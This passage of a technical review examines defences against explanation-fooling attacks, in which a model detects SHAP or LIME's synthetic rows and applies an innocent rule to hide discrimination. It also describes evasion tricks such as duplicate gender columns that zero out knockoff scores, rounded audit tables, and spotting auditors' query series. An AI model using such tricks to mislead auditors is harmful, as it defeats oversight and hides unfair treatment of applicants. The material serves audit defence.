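The credit test used only one of the three datasets from the original attack. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) lists five defences against that attack, and the other four were each tested on at least three datasets. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja used all three original datasets, as did Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*. The SAGE simulation, however, tests a defence for global explanations, and Baniecki and Biecek found few studies of such defences.

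The Communities and Crime dataset would have been the most informative addition to these tests. Two of Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja's generators made LIME much harder to manipulate on COMPAS and German Credit, but not on this dataset. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suspect that its 100 features depend on each other too strongly. Many are shares of a population, such as the white share and the Asian share, which have to add up to a whole. A detector could learn such a rule, which their generators were unlikely to reproduce exactly.

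This problem would be stricter for knockoffs. Suppose three shares always add up to 100%. The swap condition requires the total to stay at 100% when a knockoff replaces the first share and the other two keep their real values. The knockoff must therefore equal the original, and the feature's SHAP value is zero. If the shares add up to only approximately 100%, the knockoff can differ from the original, but not by much. The sensitive feature in this dataset is one of the shares, so an auditor might have to choose between knockoffs that a detector can identify and scores too small to reveal the use of race.

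Blesch and colleagues write that preparing knockoffs in advance "drastically reduces computational complexity", but they report no running times. They also didn't compare knockoffs with conditional imputation. That comparison could have shown how much accuracy an auditor loses by using knockoffs. It would have been easy in their simulation, because the conditional distributions of normal data follow from a simple formula and four features form only sixteen coalitions. Deep knockoffs appear only in an illustration, where they fill in the right half of a handwritten digit.

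Another open question is how knockoffs change the scores of models that haven't been manipulated. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja checked this for their own method with four kinds of classifier on three datasets and found that its SHAP scores differed little from ordinary ones. Knockoff scores may well differ more, as they did in the two-feature example.

Blesch and colleagues call for a benchmark comparing the speed and accuracy of different ways to compute Shapley values, including conditional ones. Nobody appears to have published such a benchmark that includes SHAP or SAGE with knockoff imputation. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the experiments either, although the code is public. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tried Gaussian knockoffs in a later version of their study, but according to Blesch and colleagues they combined them with IME, another method for estimating Shapley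 values, and not with SHAP or SAGE.

More datasets would help with a general problem in machine-learning research that Blesch raises in the dissertation. Researchers who keep testing on the same few benchmarks may develop methods that suit those benchmarks and little else. Blesch gives digit recognition and credit assessment as examples of tasks that may be simpler than real applications.

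## What knockoff imputation leaves undefended, and other defences

Blesch and colleagues claim that a bank needs a fair model to pass an audit with knockoff-imputed SHAP. Partly discriminatory models are one exception, but a bank can also pass with an unfair model and no detector for the auditor's rows. Good knockoffs can stop the bank from treating those rows differently from its customers' rows, but they don't ensure that the SHAP scores reveal discrimination.

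### What the argument establishes

If the knockoffs are perfect, the detector can only guess. If they are imperfect, probability theory still sets a limit:

$$P(\omega\text{ classifies an imputed row as synthetic})\;\le\;P(\omega\text{ classifies a real row as synthetic})+d$$

Here $d$ is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of rows. If $d$ is 0.1, a detector with a fidelity of 95% can recognise at most 15% of the imputed rows. This limit applies to every detector that classifies one row at a time. But it is an average over applicants, so the bank could still hide gender well for a few of them.

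The auditor doesn't know $d$, but can get a lower bound on it by training a classifier to separate imputed rows from real ones. The bank may have a better classifier. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) remarks that knockoffs follow the distribution of the original variables only under certain conditions, and doubts that these hold in most realistic cases. Knockoffs are difficult to generate for credit tables because the tables mix numbers with categories. Blesch finds it astonishing that researchers who develop knockoffs have given such tables so little attention, and notes that some methods supposedly extend to them but no software implements the extension.

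The limit also assumes that the auditor's table describes the bank's actual customers. Suppose the bank supplies the table and rounds every income to the nearest hundred euros, while real applications contain exact incomes. An accurate sampler will reproduce the rounding. The model can then apply the innocent rule whenever the income is a multiple of 100, which a real customer's income rarely is. Even the unaltered row of the applicant under study comes from the rounded table, so the auditor sees only the innocent rule's outputs.

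Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to give inspectors access to the training data of sensitive models. That would help only if the inspectors could check that the data were genuine. In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, the auditor collects real rows independently of the bank. This avoids the problem but, according to the paper, can be expensive or difficult.

Finally, the defence works only if the detector cannot compare rows. To explain one decision, SHAP sends the model a long series of rows that share values with the same applicant, unlike any ordinary stream of applications. Even if each row is realistic, a bank that answers the queries on its own server could notice the pattern and apply the innocent rule until the series ends. Carmichael and Scheirer advise auditors to limit the rate of their queries to avoid suspicion. It would be safer to run a fixed copy of the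 model on the auditor's own computer, with no memory of earlier queries.

### Discrimination that the score for gender misses

Suppose 60% of a bank's female applicants work part-time, but only 10% of its male applicants do. The bank removes gender from its model and rejects everyone who works part-time, so it turns away 60% of the women and 10% of the men. The knockoff-imputed SHAP value of gender is still exactly zero for every applicant, because the model doesn't use gender.

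Conditional imputation would attribute part of a rejection to gender. If the output is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the average output is 0.65. A woman who works part-time gets 0, and conditional SHAP attributes 0.125 of the 0.65 shortfall to gender and 0.525 to part-time work. But the simplest way to find this kind of discrimination is to compare the rejection rates of men and women, which requires no attribution method.

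The bank may not intend the result. Part-time work could be a reasonable predictor of default, and whether the bank may use it is then a legal question that no feature attribution can settle. A low score for gender shows at most that the model makes little use of the gender column.

Blesch and colleagues warn that a bank could tone down the score of a sensitive feature by adding correlated features to the model, because Shapley values spread credit among them. With knockoffs, the bank could do much more than tone it down. Suppose the model's output is 1 point higher than average for men and 1 point lower for women, and also depends on the loan rate. Suppose also that there are as many men as women, and that gender is unrelated to the loan rate. The bank then adds columns that the model ignores but that match gender exactly, such as the form of address (Mr or Ms). The table gives the size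 of gender's SHAP value.

| Copies of gender in the table | Marginal imputation | Conditional imputation | Knockoff imputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Nine | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The form of address determines gender, so the knockoff has to equal the original, which produces zeros just as it does with population shares that add up to 100%. The loan rate keeps its score and appears in the audit as the only feature that matters, although the model treats every woman worse than an otherwise identical man. This happens even with perfect knockoffs, and the bank needs no detector for it.

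An auditor who notices the duplicate can treat the two columns as a single feature and replace them together. This is easy when the duplicate is a form of address, but harder when occupation, working hours and several other columns together predict gender almost perfectly, because the auditor has to decide which of them to group with gender.

Researchers have found other ways to manipulate explanations. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2022) shows that a dishonest company can change marginally imputed scores by choosing which background data to use. *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (2024) shows that altering a model's outputs can also make Shapley values misleading, although SHAP can detect this in some settings.

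### Other defences

The defence most similar to knockoff imputation is that of Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, which fills in missing values using a data generator trained on real rows. Like knockoffs, it requires representative data and permission to run the model on new inputs. They tried three generators, based on an autoencoder (a neural network that compresses and reconstructs data), a network of bell-shaped functions, and a forest of random trees. They also let the attacker train its detector on data from the same generators, and tested every pairing of the attacker's generator with the defender's. This makes their tests harder than the main credit test of Blesch and colleagues.

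The random trees protected SHAP best. The autoencoder did badly, even making LIME easier to deceive, which Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja attribute to poorly chosen settings. An auditor may have to try several generators and, without knowing the bank's detector, will find it hard to tell which one works.

Their defence also worked less well for SHAP than for LIME. They suspect that this is because LIME uses complete generated rows, while SHAP combines generated values with the applicant's real ones. The mixture can be impossible even if both rows are realistic. The swap condition rules this out, which is the main theoretical advantage of knockoffs over an ordinary generator. Blesch and colleagues object that generators come without guarantees and may fail if they fit the data poorly, but in practice this is also true of knockoff samplers. Their paper doesn't compare the two on the same data.

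IME, the Shapley method with which Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja later tried Gaussian knockoffs, was already fairly hard to deceive without any generator. It fills in missing features with values that occur in the data, while SHAP in these experiments used cluster centres. Some of SHAP's weakness may therefore come from the cluster centres rather than from marginal imputation itself, though the two methods also estimate the scores differently.

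#### Catching the bank in the act

Carmichael and Scheirer look for signs that a model is hiding something. Their method runs the model on a set of real rows and stores the outputs. For each row that SHAP or LIME generates, it then finds the 15 most similar real rows and checks whether the model gave them the same output. It scores the generated row by

$$s=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}}+d_{\text{same}}}$$

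where $d_{\text{same}}$ is the distance to the farthest of the 15 neighbours with the same output, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the distance to the farthest with a different output. If no neighbour has a particular output, the corresponding distance counts as infinite. The score is therefore 1 when all the neighbours agree with the generated row and 0 when none do. An adversarial model that rejects women but applies an innocent rule to synthetic rows will often accept a synthetic woman whose real neighbours it rejected.

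The auditor then compares the scores of generated rows with those of real rows that the method has not used before. In effect, the test measures how much lower the average score is for the generated rows. Carmichael and Scheirer tried it on the three datasets of the original attack, with these results:

| Explanation method | Difference without a detector (three models) | Difference with a detector (five models) |
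|---|---|---|
| SHAP | −0.05 to 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.25 |
| LIME | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.30 |

A threshold between the two columns catches every adversarial model without a false alarm. The gap is wide for SHAP, but for LIME the threshold has to lie between 0.11 and 0.12, and an auditor with a new dataset would not know that in advance. All the models also followed simple rules. A complicated model may give odd outputs for impossible people without being adversarial, and the test could wrongly flag it.

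The method needs few real rows, since it worked almost as well on COMPAS with a tenth of the data. It can also repair the explanation by discarding generated rows with suspicious outputs and drawing new ones, which brought race back to the top of the rankings on COMPAS. In one of the two LIME attacks on Communities and Crime, the repair made the sensitive feature rank second more often but did not make it rank first more often, though the test still detected the deception.

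Carmichael and Scheirer didn't test a bank that uses the deception only occasionally, and they cite earlier work showing that infrequent manipulation is hard to detect. Their test also depends on the unrealistic rows that knockoffs are meant to eliminate. If the detector flags no rows as generated, the model never switches rules, so there is no switching for the test to detect.

#### Using only real rows

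Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, avoid invented rows altogether. Their method needs only a table of real rows and the outputs that the system has already given for them. It learns to predict those outputs from whatever features happen to be available:

$$C(x)\approx F\Bigl(G+\sum_{j\in J}f_j(x_j)\Bigr)\quad\text{for every set of features } J$$

$C(x)$ is the system's output, $G$ is a starting guess for a person we know nothing about, and $f_j(x_j)$ is how much the guess should change once the value of feature *j* is known. When the output is a yes or no, $F$ turns the total into a probability. During training, the method leaves out random sets of features, so each $f_j$ has to be useful whichever other features are present. A missing feature drops out of the sum and needs no imputed value. The size of $f_j(x_j)$ is the feature's importance for that person.

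Rawal and colleagues tested Rule of Thumb against adversarial models for loan approval and criminal justice. In each of ten experiments, it ranked the sensitive feature first in more than 89% of cases, and in six experiments it did so every time. SHAP and LIME did so in at most 5% of cases, with one exception, where they still ranked the decoy feature first more often than the sensitive one. Rule of Thumb's recovery rates are the highest reported for any of the defences here, and no detector can lower them by recognising synthetic rows, because the method doesn't use any.

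The method also suits auditors who cannot query the system. An alternative is to train an imitation of the system and run SHAP on that. Rawal and colleagues did this in a replication of an audit of Amazon's product rankings, and found that imitations with almost the same accuracy gave different explanations. A company could therefore dispute any finding by pointing to another imitation. Rawal and colleagues add that the European Union's AI Act gives regulators access to a system's outputs on existing data, but not always the means to try new inputs.

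But the scores measure how well a feature predicts the output, and a feature can predict the output without the model using it. In the part-time work example, Rule of Thumb would give gender a score because women are rejected more often. This helps an auditor looking for unequal outcomes, but it cannot show whether the bank used gender or something correlated with it.

The sum also leaves out combinations of features. Suppose a bank gives credit to all younger men and all older women but to no one else, and the four groups are equal in size. Half of the men and half of the women get credit, so gender alone predicts nothing and scores zero, although it decides every case once age is known. Knockoff-imputed SHAP could reveal gender's influence here. Rule of Thumb also relies on genuine outputs, which a bank could falsify if it supplies its own records.

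### The case for unrealistic rows

All these defences treat impossible applicants as a weakness or do without them. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, give a reason to use more of them. They study the common practice of dropping a feature when its average absolute SHAP value over a dataset is small, and prove that this can go wrong. A feature can have a SHAP value of zero for every real row even though the model clearly depends on it, because SHAP also runs the model on unrealistic rows, where the model's outputs can mask the dependence.

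Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the table separately and explain the resulting rows as well. The shuffled table contains 22-year-olds with 35 years of employment, so SHAP explains such people as well as using them to fill in missing values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature's average score is small over this wider population, an analyst can safely discard the feature. The result also holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular way to approximate SHAP values.

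Knockoffs cannot give this assurance. In the form-of-address example, gender has a knockoff score of zero for everybody, yet deleting it from the model's formula would change the decisions. Shuffling breaks the link between gender and form of address, creating records of men addressed as "Ms", so gender gets its full score.

But an adversarial model can recognise most of the shuffled rows. A score of exactly zero would still be conclusive, but the auditor has to decide which nonzero scores are small enough to ignore. If only 1% of the shuffled rows look real, a gender rule applied only to rows that look real affects at most 1% of the outputs in the shuffled table, even though it decides the case of every actual customer.

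### Misleading scores from honest models

A model with no detector can also produce misleading SHAP scores, even when the rows are all realistic and the calculation is exact. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, give an example with two independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
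| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, feature 1 has a SHAP value of 0 and feature 2 has a SHAP value of 0.25. One would expect feature 1 to get the credit, because the output is 1 as long as feature 1 stays at 1, regardless of feature 2. The average output is 0.75 with neither feature known, 1 with only feature 1 known, 1.25 with only feature 2 known, and 1 with both known. Feature 1 therefore raises the average by 0.25 if it is added first and lowers it by 0.25 if it is added second, which averages to 0. Feature 2 raises it by 0.5 if it is added first and leaves it unchanged if it is added second, which averages to 0.25.

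Independent copies of the features are valid knockoffs here, and if they are used, all three kinds of imputation give these scores. The problem arises because the payoff is an average output. Learning feature 1 raises the average in one case and lowers it in the other, and the two changes cancel.

Létoffé and colleagues therefore keep the Shapley formula but replace the value function. They propose several new value functions and say that SHAP scores defined this way avoid all the known cases of this kind. They also describe a small change to the SHAP software that removes some of the problems with almost no loss of speed.

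A different payoff can help, such as defining the value of a coalition as the share of rows whose output equals that of the row being explained. This share is 1 whenever feature 1 is known and one half otherwise, so feature 1 now scores 0.5 and feature 2 scores 0. But a new payoff does not make the imputed rows more realistic, so an auditor who expects deception would still have to combine it with knockoffs or another defence.
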